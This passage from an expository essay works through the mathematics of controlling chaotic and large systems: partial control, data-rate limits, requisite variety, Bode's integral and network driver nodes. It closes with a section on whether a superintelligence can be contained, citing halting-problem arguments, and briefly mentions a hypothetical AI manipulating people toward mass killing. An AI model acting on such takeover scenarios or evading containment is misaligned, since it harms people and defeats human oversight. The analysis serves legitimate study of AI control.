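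Within months, Ditto, Rauseo and Spano ran an early laboratory test, which Physics Today's *Controlling chaos* cites. They used a thin metal ribbon whose stiffness depends on the surrounding magnetic field. In an oscillating field, the upright ribbon bent back and forth chaotically. Small changes to the field held the ribbon to a motion that repeated every cycle or every second cycle, and the researchers switched between the two at will. They had no equations for the ribbon and worked from measurements of its motion. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* lists later successes with an electrical circuit, a laser, a loop of convecting fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

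An experimenter can use small changes in a parameter to select any of many quite different motions in a chaotic system. If a system already has a stable periodic orbit, changes of the same size only shift that orbit slightly, as the same review notes. *Control of chaos in the vicinity of the Earth–Moon L5 Lagrangian point* (2015) applies the method to keeping a spacecraft in orbit near a point that moves with the Earth and the Moon. The paper also describes simpler schemes that shake a system regularly or randomly without measuring its state. These sometimes replace chaos with a repeating motion, but the operator can't choose which one.

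*Nonlinear feedback for control of chaos* describes two practical weaknesses of the method. A computer has to calculate a correction every cycle, which is difficult in very fast systems, and noise sometimes throws the path far from the chosen orbit. In the worked example, a push of 0.02 would take x out of range, and the controller would have to wait again for it to return.

### Corrections smaller than the noise

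Keeping a chaotic system within limits does not require making it follow one particular orbit. Das and Yorke (2018), in *Avoiding extremes using Partial Control*, describe a method for chaotic systems that would eventually leave an acceptable region without control. The method keeps the system inside that region even though each correction is smaller than the noise.

The standard example is a rule with a graph shaped like a tent. It replaces x with 3x if x is at most ½, and with 3(1 − x) if x is larger. The acceptable region is the interval from 0 to 1. Any x between ⅓ and ⅔ goes to a value above 1, so a third of the interval empties at the first step and a third of the remainder at each later step. After ten steps, fewer than 2 per cent of starting values are still inside. Noise then adds up to 0.05 in either direction at every step, and a correction follows:

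next x = rule(x) + noise + correction.

Capeáns and Sanjuán (2021), in *Beyond partial control*, calculated that corrections of at most 0.03 are enough to keep x in the interval for ever. They found a safe set in eight separate pieces, and the controller moves x to the nearest piece at each step. One can check this by solving for the ends of the pieces:

| Piece | Range | Where the rule sends it, before noise | Pieces on either side |
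| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.010 to 0.027 | 0.030 to 0.081 | A and B |
| B | 0.084 to 0.101 | 0.252 to 0.303 | C and D |
| C | 0.232 to 0.249 | 0.697 to 0.748 | E and F |
| D | 0.306 to 0.323 | 0.919 to 0.970 | G and H |
| E | 0.677 to 0.694 | 0.919 to 0.970 | G and H |
| F | 0.751 to 0.768 | 0.697 to 0.748 | E and F |
| G | 0.899 to 0.916 | 0.252 to 0.303 | C and D |
| H | 0.973 to 0.990 | 0.030 to 0.081 | A and B |

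The rule sends each piece into the gap between two other pieces. A large push from the noise then carries x most of the way to one of them, or a little past it. With hardly any noise, x stays in the gap, which is 0.057 wide, so it is at most 0.0285 from the nearer piece. The farthest x can land beyond the outer edge of a pair is 0.03. The controller can therefore always move x onto a piece, and the published bound is right. The exact minimum is about 0.0290. Below that, the controller can't move x from the middle of the gap to either piece, and the whole safe set disappears.

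Corrections can be smaller than the noise because the controller only has to move x to whichever piece is within reach after the noise has acted, not cancel the noise. For example, the rule sends x = 0.24, in piece C, to 0.72. If the noise is zero, only piece E is within 0.03, so the controller moves x down to 0.694. If the noise is +0.01, x lands on 0.73, and only piece F is within reach. From E the next step leads to G or H, near the top of the interval, while from F it leads to E or F again.

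The noise thus determines the route, except when x lands in a strip 0.003 wide in the middle of the gap, where the controller can choose the piece. This happens about 3 per cent of the time if the noise is spread evenly. Wherever x starts, it may be in any of the eight pieces three steps later. An observer who doesn't know the noise can be certain that x will be in the safe set a million steps from now, but can't predict where in the set it will be even three steps ahead.

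This guarantee covers only the values of x after each correction. Just before a correction, x can be as low as −0.02 or as high as 1.02. If even a moment outside the interval would be fatal, the designer has to start the calculation from a narrower region.

A system that begins outside the safe set needs larger corrections for a while. Capeáns and Sanjuán give a strategy that brought all 1,000 starting points across the interval into the safe set within six steps. This makes the safe set an attractor, as the thermostat's cycle is for a room that starts too cold.

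The method also works in simulations of less artificial systems. *Partial control of chaos* (Capeáns, Sabuco and Sanjuán, 2018) reviews examples with two or more state variables, where the safe set is found by the same kind of trimming that produces a viability kernel. For the Hénon map, a standard chaotic rule in two dimensions, corrections of 0.18 are enough against noise of 0.3. For a driven oscillator, corrections of about 0.0475 are enough against noise of 0.08. All these ratios of correction to noise are close to 0.6, but that is a pattern in the examples rather than a law.

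Das and Yorke applied the idea to a toy model of an economy, in which growth that is too fast leads to a crash and a slow recovery. They counted any value of the growth variable below 0.5 as a crash. With noise of up to 0.05, chosen to make the crashes worse, the variable averaged 0.59 and crashed repeatedly. With corrections of up to 0.04, it stayed above 0.57 and averaged 0.72. They present the model as an illustration, not as a way to rescue the world economy. It shows that small corrections can prevent crashes in a chaotic system without anyone choosing the system's path, which is a precise version of what Meadows's kayaker does.

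### The price in bits

A controller that keeps correcting a system has to keep receiving information about it, and the minimum amount depends on how fast the system magnifies errors. The simplest case is

x(k+1) = 3x(k) + u(k),

where x(k) is the state at step k and u(k) the input. With no input, x triples at every step. This system is not chaotic, since x grows without limit, but it separates nearby paths as fast as the tent rule does.

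Suppose the controller knows at the start only that x is somewhere in an interval of width 1, and a sensor sends it one of two messages (one bit) at each step. However the sensor divides the interval between the messages, one part is at least ½ wide. The controller must apply the same input to every x in that part, because they all produce the same message. The rule stretches the part to a width of at least 1.5, and the input can only shift it. After ten steps, the range of possible values is at least about 58 wide, and it keeps growing, so the controller can't keep x bounded, however strong its inputs are.

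Three messages divide the interval into thirds, and each third stretches back to a width of exactly 1. If x starts between −½ and ½, the controller can keep it in that range forever by adding 1 when x is in the lowest third, 0 when it is in the middle third and −1 when it is in the highest. Sending one of three messages takes log₂ 3, or about 1.58, bits per step.

| Messages per step | Bits per step | Width after one step | Width after ten steps |
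| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.056 |

A cleverer code can't lower the required rate. In n steps at R bits a step, the sensor can select at most 2^(nR) different input sequences. Each sequence can bring only a range of starting values W/3ⁿ wide into a final band of width W, because the rule multiplies every difference by 3ⁿ over those steps. To cover all the starting values as n grows, 2^R must be at least 3. R is an average, so the sensor could send one bit at one step and two bits at each of the next two. Alternating between one and two bits averages only 1.5, so the width grows by an eighth every two steps.

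Three messages are not enough when there is noise. If the noise is up to 0.05 in either direction, the uncertain range widens by 0.1 at every step with three messages, but settles at a width of 0.4 with four.

Engineers call the general result the *data-rate theorem*. Kawan and Delvenne (2014), in *Network entropy and data rates required for networked control*, state it for linear systems. The minimum data rate, in bits per step, is the sum of log₂|λ| over the unstable eigenvalues λ, which are the factors by which errors grow at each step in the system's separate unstable directions. Directions in which errors shrink add nothing to the sum. The required rate is often modest. A system with a million independent directions, in each of which errors double every day, needs a million bits a day, which a mobile phone can send in about a second. Installing the sensors to supply the right million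 bits, and the machinery to act on them, would be far harder.

### Invariance entropy

For nonlinear systems, mathematicians count input sequences in the same way. Let Q be the set in which the system has to stay, and let r(n, Q) be the smallest number of input sequences such that, for every starting state in Q, at least one of them keeps the path in Q for n steps. The *invariance entropy* of Q is

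h(Q) = limit of (1/n) log₂ r(n, Q) as n grows.

Invariance entropy measures how quickly the list of necessary input sequences grows, and so how many bits per step the controller needs to pick the right one. For the tripling system and the interval from −½ to ½, the list for n steps has 3ⁿ entries, so the entropy is log₂ 3.

In a chaotic system, part of the stretching is harmless to someone who only wants the path to stay in Q. Kawan (2020), in *Control of chaos with minimal information transfer*, proved a lower bound for a large class of chaotic sets, under some technical conditions. The controller needs at least the sum of the positive Lyapunov exponents, measured in bits, minus the *metric entropy*. The sum measures the total instability, and the metric entropy measures the part of it that moves paths around inside Q without pushing them out. His theorem covers systems that can also run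 backwards in time, which one-line rules like the tent can't, but the same subtraction works for them:

| Rule and goal | Total instability (bits per step) | Part that does not lead out | Information needed, at least |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4x(1 − x), stay between 0 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4x(1 − x), stay close to ¾ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Slope-three tent, stay between 0 and 1 | 1.58 | 1 | 0.58 |
| Slope-three tent, stay close to ¾ | 1.58 | 0 | 1.58 |

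The 0.58 for the tent rule also follows from a direct count. Only two thirds of the interval stays within the limits at each step, so one fixed sequence of inputs can keep at most (⅔)ⁿ of the starting values within them for n steps. The controller therefore needs at least (3/2)ⁿ sequences to cover every starting value, and log₂(3/2) is 0.58.

Staying within limits takes less information than following a path, by one bit per step in both examples. If a chaotic attractor already lies inside the set and the system starts in its basin, the controller needs no information. The remark in MIT News that a chaotic system without enough information would spiral out of control is true of the tent map but false of 4x(1 − x).

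Staying within limits can require a steady supply of information even without positive Lyapunov exponents. In the preprint *Invariance Entropy in the Dust*, Yao (2026) constructs a system in which nearby paths don't separate exponentially, yet staying in the set takes one bit per unit of time. Each starting state contains an endless list of pluses and minuses, and the set is so thin that the path stays exactly in it only if the input copies the list. The effect of a wrong input shrinks as time passes, so if the set is widened by any margin, however small, mistakes after a certain time no longer matter and the long-run rate falls to zero. Yao built the example to settle two open mathematical questions, and engineers are unlikely to meet it, but it gives another reason to specify a band with some width.

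### What the guarantees depend on

Chaos does rule out plans in which someone makes a single move and relies on a long chain of particular consequences. AI Impacts mentions stories in which an AI says something that slightly changes a person's tone of voice, setting off events that end with factories built to kill everyone. Without corrections along the way, such a plan faces the same limit on prediction as the pinball launch, and more intelligence would barely raise that limit. A persuader who can watch how people react and try again needs far less foresight.

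A controller that keeps sensing and acting can keep a chaotic system within limits, and can sometimes hold it to a chosen orbit. Partial control shows most clearly what this requires, because each of its assumptions can be expressed as a quantity.

The controller needs a sufficiently accurate map, the rule that gives the next state from the current one. If the tent's true slope is 3.1 instead of 3, the controller's calculations within the safe set are wrong by up to 0.032. This error counts as noise, leaving only 0.018 of the 0.05 allowance for real disturbances. The method of Ott, Grebogi and Yorke requires knowing only the behaviour near one orbit, which experimenters can measure.

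Partial control requires timely sensing, because the controller has to measure where the noise has taken x before it chooses the correction. If it had to choose first, corrections smaller than the noise would be useless. Noise of up to 0.05 could exactly cancel any correction of up to 0.03, and x would follow the uncontrolled rule out of the interval. In the boundary test for the heated room, the controller does have to choose first. Missing a step also makes control harder, because the rule triples the old noise to as much as 0.15 before new noise adds up to 0.05 more. The disturbance before the next correction can then be four times the usual maximum.

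The noise also has to stay within its bound. From x = 0.24, a single push of −0.1 takes x to 0.62 instead of somewhere near 0.72. The full correction raises it only to 0.65, which is outside the safe set. The rule then sends it to 1.05, and even a full correction returns it to the interval only if the next noise pushes it down by at least 0.02.

A laser or a metal ribbon in a laboratory can meet all these conditions, but an economy probably can't, because nobody knows its map, the figures arrive late, and no one can put a limit on the size of the shocks. So the control of chaos does not answer Hayek's argument. But missing knowledge, late data and unlimited shocks would also prevent control in a system without chaos, such as the heated room.

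The weather lies between the laser and the economy. Meteorologists know its physics well and measure it constantly. AI Impacts grants that it is partly controllable, for instance by seeding clouds, if people adjust their inputs every day as the uncertainty grows. How far such control could go depends on how strong those inputs are, how closely instruments can track the atmosphere, and which limits people want to keep the weather within, none of which is determined by the ten-day limit on forecasts.

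## How variety, information and network size limit control

A system can be hard to control because it is large, even if it isn't chaotic. A city has more things that can go wrong than a house, more to measure, and more parts to reach. Several theorems quantify these difficulties. Control shrinks as a system grows if the controller's responses, measurements and points of contact don't grow too, but the theorems don't imply that it must shrink.

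### Ten disturbances and four responses

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby described regulation as a game played on a table. The disturbance determines the row. The regulator then selects a column based on that row, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

Suppose the water in a reservoir is at its mark in the evening. Overnight rain raises it by a whole number of centimetres from 1 to 10, and in the morning the keeper can lower it by 0, 3, 6 or 9 cm. The cells show how far above or below the mark the water ends up, with the keeper's best choices in bold.

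| Rain | Release 0 | Release 3 | Release 6 | Release 9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | **1** | −2 | −5 | −8 |
| 2 | 2 | **−1** | −4 | −7 |
| 3 | 3 | **0** | −3 | −6 |
| 4 | 4 | **1** | −2 | −5 |
| 5 | 5 | 2 | **−1** | −4 |
| 6 | 6 | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| 7 | 7 | 4 | **1** | −2 |
| 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | **−1** |
| 9 | 9 | 6 | 3 | **0** |
| 10 | 10 | 7 | 4 | **1** |

The keeper can hold the reservoir to three levels, but no rule could hold it to two. No column contains the same number twice, so with the same release, different amounts of rain lead to different levels. With four releases to choose from, the keeper can bring at most four amounts of rain to one level and at most eight to two levels. There are ten amounts, so at least three levels are needed.

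This is Ashby's *law of requisite variety*. If no column repeats an outcome, r disturbances and c responses leave at least r/c outcomes. By "variety" he meant the number of distinct possibilities. The law also shows how many responses the keeper needs for an allowed set of a given width:

| Levels the owner accepts | Fewest releases needed |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 2 |
| 10 | 1 |

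Ashby restated the law in terms of *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The entropy of n equally likely possibilities is log₂ n, and it is lower if some are likelier than others. With D for the disturbance, R for the response and E for the outcome,

H(E) ≥ H(D) − H(R).

If all ten amounts of rain are equally likely, H(D) is 3.32 bits. The keeper's choices have an entropy of 1.90 bits, so at least 1.43 bits of uncertainty must remain in the level. The rule in the table leaves 1.57 bits.

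If there are ten reservoirs, each with its own independent rain, ten billion different nights are possible. If one keeper must make the same release from all ten, she still has only four responses, so by the law at least 2.5 billion outcomes remain. If each reservoir has its own keeper, there are about a million combined responses and only 59,049 outcomes, and in each of those outcomes every reservoir is within a centimetre of its mark.

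Ashby wrote that, by the law, Hitler's control over Germany, commonly said to be total, amounted to "just 1 man-power, and no more". He also set an exercise about a general who faces ten divisions, each of which can manoeuvre with a variety of a million bits a day. The general's ten signallers can bring him 576,000 bits a day, and he can dictate 360,000 bits of orders a day, less than 4 per cent of the enemy's ten million. In another exercise, an insect's optic nerve carries 2,000 bits a second, which is ample for responding to ten independent dangers because they require only ten bits a second.

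The weak point in the dictator example is the condition about columns. An order to close a border turns thousands of different travel plans into the same outcome, so one response can remove a great deal of variety. Much of what ten divisions do also makes no difference to the general. Ashby allowed for effects of this kind by subtracting a further term, K, for the variety that disappears without any change of response:

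H(E) ≥ H(D) − K − H(R).

Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Law of Requisite Variety* warns that a popular version of the law omits K and so says a controller must have at least as much variety as the disturbances, which is not true in general. The page's counterexample is a bacterium that can only increase or decrease its rate of random movement, yet finds food and avoids poisons in a complicated environment. A thermostat with two settings works well in widely varying weather for similar reasons. The room responds slowly, which averages out brief gusts, the thermostat's band allows many temperatures, and switching on and off through the night can produce a huge number of different heating patterns.

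In *The Status of Requisite Variety*, Dewhurst (1991) called the law of requisite variety "a limited tautology" and argued that treating it as an empirical truth may cause designers to miss options. Ashby would have accepted part of this, since he wrote that the law concerns possible arrangements of a table and owes nothing to experiment. So the law can't show that an economy is beyond control. Someone could use it to show that a particular scheme will fail, but would first have to count the disturbances that matter and check how many of them one response can deal with.

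### What a bit of measurement buys

The reservoir keeper always knew how much rain had fallen. A controller with plenty of responses and no measurements has nothing on which to base its choice among them. Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, worked out how much the measurements can be worth. Let X be the state of the system and C the setting of the controller. Then

ΔH(closed) ≤ ΔH(open) + I(X; C).

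The left side is the fall in the system's entropy that a controller with feedback achieves. ΔH(open) is the largest fall it could achieve without measuring anything, and I(X; C) is the information it has gathered about the system's state. Each bit of information it gathers therefore lets it remove at most one extra bit of entropy.

Their simplest example has a system with two states, such as a coin under a cup, and a controller that can either swap the states or leave them alone. If heads and tails are equally likely, turning the coin over without looking doesn't change the odds, and neither does leaving it alone. A controller that looks first can always end with heads, so one bit of information removes one bit of uncertainty. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, it supplies only 0.53 bits, and 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain even when the controller makes the best use of it.

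Touchette and Lloyd, in *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*, give a continuous example in which a trolley is somewhere on eight metres of track and a sensor reports which one-metre section it is in. The report provides three bits of information. The controller then moves the trolley back by the matching distance, which leaves it somewhere within a single metre. Each further bit halves the remaining range.

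Some systems need no measurement, because their own motion removes the uncertainty. A ball in a bowl ends up at the bottom from any starting point, and ΔH(open) accounts for all of that fall in entropy. In a chaotic system, every available action may stretch the range of possible states. ΔH(open) is then negative, and the controller has to gather information to keep the uncertainty from growing, as in the data-rate theorem. The later paper adds that ΔH(open) has to be the maximum over all starting distributions, not just the value for the actual one, because a measurement leaves the controller with a narrower range of states, on which its actions may work better than they would have before. The inequality covers one round of measurement and action, and *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) reports analogous results for repeated rounds.

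It takes a thousand bits to record how a thousand fair coins landed if they were tossed independently. If someone has laid them all the same way up, looking at one is enough. A larger system therefore requires more measurement only to the extent that its parts vary independently, or that the controller cares about them separately. Operators of the European grid avoid most of this measurement by monitoring frequency, but Hayek's planner has no similar shortcut because the planner has to set every price.

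The bound is of limited use for judging safety, because entropy measures how uncertain an outcome is, not how bad it is. A house that is certain to burn down has very little entropy. A reactor that is within its limits on 99 days in 100 leaves only 0.08 bits of uncertainty about whether it is within them today, but the one day outside them could be disastrous. Touchette and Lloyd describe the ability to limit entropy as a prerequisite for control, rather than the whole of it.

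### The waterbed

Feedback that suppresses disturbances at some frequencies usually amplifies them at others, as pushing down one part of a waterbed raises another. The engineer Hendrik Bode published this trade-off in 1945. A controller can still face it even if it measures more and responds more strongly.

To state it, compare the output's swings with and without feedback. The *sensitivity* |S(ω)| is the ratio of the two for a disturbance of frequency ω. If it is ½, feedback halves the effect of the disturbance, and if it is 2, feedback doubles it. Emami-Naeini and de Roover (2019), in *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints*, give Bode's result as

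∫ ln |S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

The logarithm is negative where feedback reduces disturbances and positive where it amplifies them, so the two areas must cancel. Suppose a controller cuts disturbances to a tenth over a band of frequencies one unit wide. If all the amplification falls in a band four units wide, it averages about 78 per cent there. If it is spread over 24 units, it averages about 10 per cent. Emami-Naeini and de Roover say such spreading is rarely practical because the controller must act over an excessive range of frequencies. They quote the engineer Gunter Stein's name for the rule, "conservation of sensitivity dirt".

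The well-insulated room shows when the rule applies. Suppose its controller reduces the heating from 2.5 degrees an hour at 18 °C to zero at 22 °C, and the weather is mild enough that the dial never reaches either end. One version of the room has a heater that warms the air at once, and the other has a radiator that responds with a lag of about an hour. The table compares the size of the temperature swings in each version with those in the same room on fixed heating.

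| Outdoor temperature repeats every | Heater acts at once | Heater acts through a radiator |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Week | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Day | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| 12 hours | 0.60 | 0.82 |
| 6 hours | 0.83 | 1.26 |
| 2 hours | 0.97 | 1.06 |

The control rule makes six-hourly swings 26 per cent worse with the radiator, because the heat arrives when the room has already begun to warm up. With the instant heater, the rule doesn't make swings worse at any frequency.

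Bode's result does not cover the instant heater because it holds only under certain conditions. The system must be linear, its equations must not change over time, and feedback must leave it stable. Its transfer function around the loop must be *rational*, meaning one polynomial divided by another. The denominator must have at least two more roots (*poles*) than the numerator has (*zeros*), so that the loop responds very weakly to fast changes. With the instant heater, the loop has only one extra pole, and the radiator adds the second. Emami-Naeini and de Roover work through another loop with one extra pole, in which the suppressed area exceeds the amplified area by π/2. Every real heater has some lag, so the exception is an idealisation, but a very fast heater comes close to it by spreading the amplification thinly over frequencies where there is little to amplify.

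If the uncontrolled system is unstable and its errors grow at rate p, the amplified area must exceed the suppressed area by πp rather than equal it. A fast-growing instability therefore makes control harder in two ways, since it also raises the required data rate. The hardest case is an unstable system that also tends to move first in the wrong direction, like an aeroplane that sinks a little before it climbs. The wrong-way response shows up as a zero at a positive value z. A weighted version of the integral that Emami-Naeini and de Roover cite then implies that feedback must amplify some disturbance by a factor of at least (z + p)/|z − p|. This factor is 3 if z is twice p. It rises to 21 if z is only 10% larger than p, and such a system is close to useless however good its controller.

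Engineers are still finding out how far the trade-off extends. Muramatsu (2025), in *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, studied a controller for machines whose disturbances nearly repeat. The controller cancels the repeating part using time delays, which make the loop non-rational, so the standard theorem doesn't cover it. Muramatsu proved that the integral is negative, so suppression can exceed amplification. The integral's value matches what the general formula gives for a loop with an excess of one, so this escape from the trade-off resembles the instant heater's. The escape is only partial, because with some settings the controller still amplifies disturbances at particular frequencies. Preventing that required keeping the loop's response within a quarter of a cycle of the disturbance.

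Bode's integral proves that even a competent controller with a perfect model can worsen some swings by smoothing others. Economies and forests are neither linear nor unchanging, so the integral does not prove that a central bank must worsen one kind of swing when it smooths another. Because this can happen, though, stability at the frequencies people monitor is only weak evidence of stability at other frequencies.

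### Counting the drivers of a network

The number of places where a controller has to act is the difficulty that most obviously grows with size. In *Controllability of Complex Networks* (2011), Liu, Slotine and Barabási proposed a way to count these places. They treated a network as a linear system in which each node has one quantity that changes in response to the nodes that link to it. They then counted the *driver nodes*, which are the nodes that need their own independent input before a controller can bring the whole network from any state to any other.

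Kalman's test requires the strength of every link, which is unknown for most real networks. Liu and his colleagues used a weaker notion, *structural controllability*, which depends only on the pattern of links. A structurally controllable network can be controlled for almost all link strengths. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* explains how this reduces the problem to finding a *maximum matching*, the largest possible set of links in which no two start at the same node or end at the same node. A node is matched if a link in this set points to it, and every unmatched node needs its own input. If all nodes are matched, one input is still necessary.

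In effect, each node can pass independent instructions to only one other node. The counting is quick even for large networks because it doesn't require trying every combination of nodes.

Liu and his colleagues applied the method to dozens of real networks. In gene regulatory networks, about 80 per cent of the nodes had to be drivers, while some social networks needed only a small fraction. According to the summary of their results in *Why we live in hierarchies* (2017), the number of drivers depends mainly on how many links each node has, and networks with few, unevenly distributed links need the most. Drivers also tend not to be hubs, the nodes with the most links, which *Handbook of Network Analysis* (2014) calls surprising.

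A hub feeding three leaves shows why. Let the input u set the rate of change of the hub's level h, and let each leaf change at a rate equal to h:

dh/dt = u, dx₁/dt = h, dx₂/dt = h, dx₃/dt = h.

All three links start at the hub, so a matching can contain only one of them. That leaves the hub and two leaves unmatched, so the network needs three drivers. The formula for sparse networks in *Towards Optimal Robustness of Network Controllability* (2019), the number of nodes minus the rank of the matrix of links, also gives three. The hub alone is not enough because it affects all the leaves equally. If they start level, they stay level, like the two rooms with equal heat loss on one heater.

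The two rooms also suggest what is wrong with the count. When one of them lost heat faster, a single heater could bring them to any pair of temperatures. In the same way, give each leaf its own rate of decay:

dx₁/dt = h − x₁, dx₂/dt = h − 2x₂, dx₃/dt = h − 3x₃.

With an input at the hub alone, the columns in Kalman's test, for the state (h, x₁, x₂, x₃), are now

(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 1), (0, −1, −2, −3) and (0, 1, 4, 9).

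These point in four independent directions, so one input is enough. If the same leaves don't decay, the first two columns are unchanged and the rest are zeros.

Cowan and colleagues made this objection in 2012 in *Nodal Dynamics, Not Degree Distributions, Determine the Structural Controllability of Complex Networks*. Most real quantities decay if nothing renews them. Proteins, for example, break down at different rates. In a diagram of the network, a node's decay is a link from the node to itself. If every node has such a link, choosing those links matches every node, and the number of inputs needed falls to one.

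*Controlling edge dynamics in complex networks* (2011) distinguishes a driver from the nodes it is attached to. When every node has a link to itself, the theorem requires only one input signal, but its construction attaches that signal to all the nodes. In the network with three leaves, connecting the signal to the hub is enough because the hub influences every other node. In a network with many separate parts, one signal would need many connections.

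The mathematics is settled. The larger count of drivers is right if nothing decays or everything decays at exactly the same rate, but one driver is enough if the decay rates are independent. Exactly equal rates would be a coincidence in nature, so Cowan and colleagues have the stronger argument about real networks, and the figure of 80 per cent reflects a modelling assumption more than it reflects genes. Neither count concerns staying within limits, for which this network may need no drivers. If the hub's level stays between −1 and 1 and the leaves start in that range, decay keeps them there.

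### Control that exists only on paper

A single input that controls everything in theory may have to do absurd things in practice. Suppose the controller can choose the hub's level freely over an unlimited time, and the leaves decay at rates 1, 2, 3 and so on. The aim is to bring one leaf from 0 to 1 while all the others are at 0 at that same moment. Measure the effort by squaring the hub's level and adding it up over time. The least effort for the hardest leaf, with the effort for a single leaf as the unit, is:

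| Number of leaves | Effort with one shared input |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 18 |
| 3 | 450 |
| 5 | About 400,000 |
| 10 | About 10 trillion |

If each of the ten leaves had its own input, the hardest would take 10 units. With a shared input, the signal has to push all the leaves hard in one direction and then the other so that the unwanted movements cancel. The signal for ten leaves is typically millions of times stronger than its net effect, so an error of one part in a million could be as large as the target.

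In *Controllability Transition and Nonlocality in Network Control* (2013), Sun and Motter found the same problem in larger linear networks. They calculated control signals for networks that passed the theoretical tests and simulated the results. With few inputs, the signals usually failed to bring the network to its target. Adding inputs raised the success rate abruptly from near zero to near one, while more precise arithmetic did not generally fix the failures. They also found that the paths were *nonlocal*, meaning that a network with few inputs might have to move very far from its starting state to reach one close by.

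A long detour may take a system through states that would destroy it, which matters if the aim is to keep the system within limits. A real network is also linear only for small changes, so the detour can take it outside the range in which the calculation is valid. Control can therefore require many more inputs in practice than the theoretical minimum of one, and the number needed tends to grow with the network. But it grows because the goal is to reach every state, which is usually more than people want.

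### Steering from one basin to another

Cornelius, Kath and Motter chose a less demanding goal in *Realistic Control of Network Dynamics* (2013). Many nonlinear networks have several attractors, some preferable to others. A power grid may settle into normal operation or a blackout, and a cell may survive or die. A controller only has to move the network's state into the preferred attractor's basin, and the network's own dynamics then carry it to the attractor.

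Often the obvious push isn't available, since an operator can disconnect a load but can't conjure up a power station. Their method looks for a permitted push in steps:

1. Simulate the network from its present state, and find the moment at which its path passes closest to the desired attractor.
2. Calculate how small changes to the starting state would move the path at that moment.
3. Among the permitted small changes, choose one that brings the path closer.
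4. Repeat from the changed starting state until the path enters the desired basin.

The small changes add up to one push, which the controller then applies to the real network.

An example with two quantities shows how an indirect push works. Let x be the condition of something nobody can adjust directly, and let y be a form of support that fades by itself. Write z for x + y/2, and suppose

dx/dt = x + y − z³, dy/dt = −y.

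It follows that dz/dt = z − z³, so z approaches 1 if it starts above zero and −1 if it starts below. As y goes to zero, x approaches the same value as z. The boundary between the basins is the line x + y/2 = 0.

Suppose x is at −0.3 with no support, so the system is heading for −1. The only permitted intervention is a single increase in y. Any increase above 0.6 is enough, and the table shows the effect of an increase of 0.8.

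| Time | x without support | x with support | Support remaining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.30 | −0.30 | 0.80 |
| 1 | −0.65 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 2 | −0.92 | 0.54 | 0.11 |
| 4 | −1.00 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| 6 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

The temporary push has a permanent effect, and its size doesn't need to be exact. If x is known only to be between −0.35 and −0.25, any push above 0.7 will work, including the 0.8 in the table.

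This gives "steered but not fully controlled" an exact meaning. A controller can steer a system to a given attractor if some permitted intervention moves the system from its present state into that attractor's basin. The system is not fully controlled if there are also states that no permitted intervention can bring about. In the example, the controller can send x to 1, but no single increase in y can make x settle at 0.5, because the controller can only choose among the few attractors the system already has.

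Steering in this sense also satisfies the bounded-set definition if the chosen attractor and the path to it lie inside the allowed set. The outputs then stay within limits until a disturbance is large enough to push the state out of the attractor's basin. Holling called the size of that disturbance ecological resilience.

Cornelius, Kath and Motter tested the method in simulations. In a model of a power grid it limited cascading failures, and in a model of signalling inside human cancer cells it identified possible drug targets. Both tests used known equations. In the small example, if the boundary were really at x + y/4 = 0, the push of 0.8 would leave the system on the wrong side, and x would still end at −1. A controller without a reliable model would have to find the boundary by trial, which is reasonable only if a failed push leaves room for another.

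## Whether an advanced AI could be kept within a safe set

People might not be able to find the boundary of the safe set by trial with a very capable AI, because the first failure could leave no chance to try again. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, repeats a common warning that people will get only one chance to control a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, though they may get several chances with weaker systems. He concludes that nobody can fully control a superintelligence. Other writers have reached similar conclusions from the theory of computation, the limits of testing and the way machines might change over time.

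The system is the AI and everything it can affect. The allowed set contains the conditions of the world that people find acceptable. People's inputs include changing the AI's instructions, blocking its outputs and switching it off.

Someone who says that such a system cannot be controlled may mean that nobody can guarantee it will stay in the allowed set forever, that nobody can make this likely, or that nobody can keep it there even for a few years. An argument that rules out the guarantee does not necessarily rule out probable or temporary control. The well-insulated room, for example, can stay in its temperature band through one very cold night but not through a winter of them.

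### A program that does harm only if another one stops

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The question of whether a program will stop is called the *halting problem*. If a tester could always answer it, someone could write a program that runs the tester on the program's own code, then runs for ever if the tester predicts it will stop and stops if the tester predicts it will run for ever. The tester would be wrong either way, so no such tester can exist.

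Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used this result to show that no program can check every other program for harm. Their proof has the following steps:

1. Take any program T and any input. T runs in isolation, so it can't harm anyone by itself.
2. Write a new program that first runs T on that input and then, if T stops, carries out an action that harms people.
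3. The new program does harm if and only if T stops.
4. A perfect harm checker, given the new program, would therefore reveal whether T stops.
5. Nothing can reveal that for every T, so there is no perfect harm checker.

For example, let T go through the even numbers above 2 and stop if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Whether such a number exists has been an open question since 1742, and a perfect harm checker would settle it.

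*Rice's theorem*, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends the result from harm to any feature of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide, for all programs, which ones have such a feature. Alfonseca and colleagues point out that "displays superintelligence" is one of these features, so people might not even be able to tell when a superintelligence has arrived. The theorem covers what programs do, not how they are written. A checker can easily tell, for example, whether a program is longer than a page or contains a particular instruction.

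Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs in general to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program, with the state of the world as input, and that some of its possible actions harm people. Checking it would then be as hard as checking every program, so they conclude that total containment is impossible in principle.

### Programs that people can check

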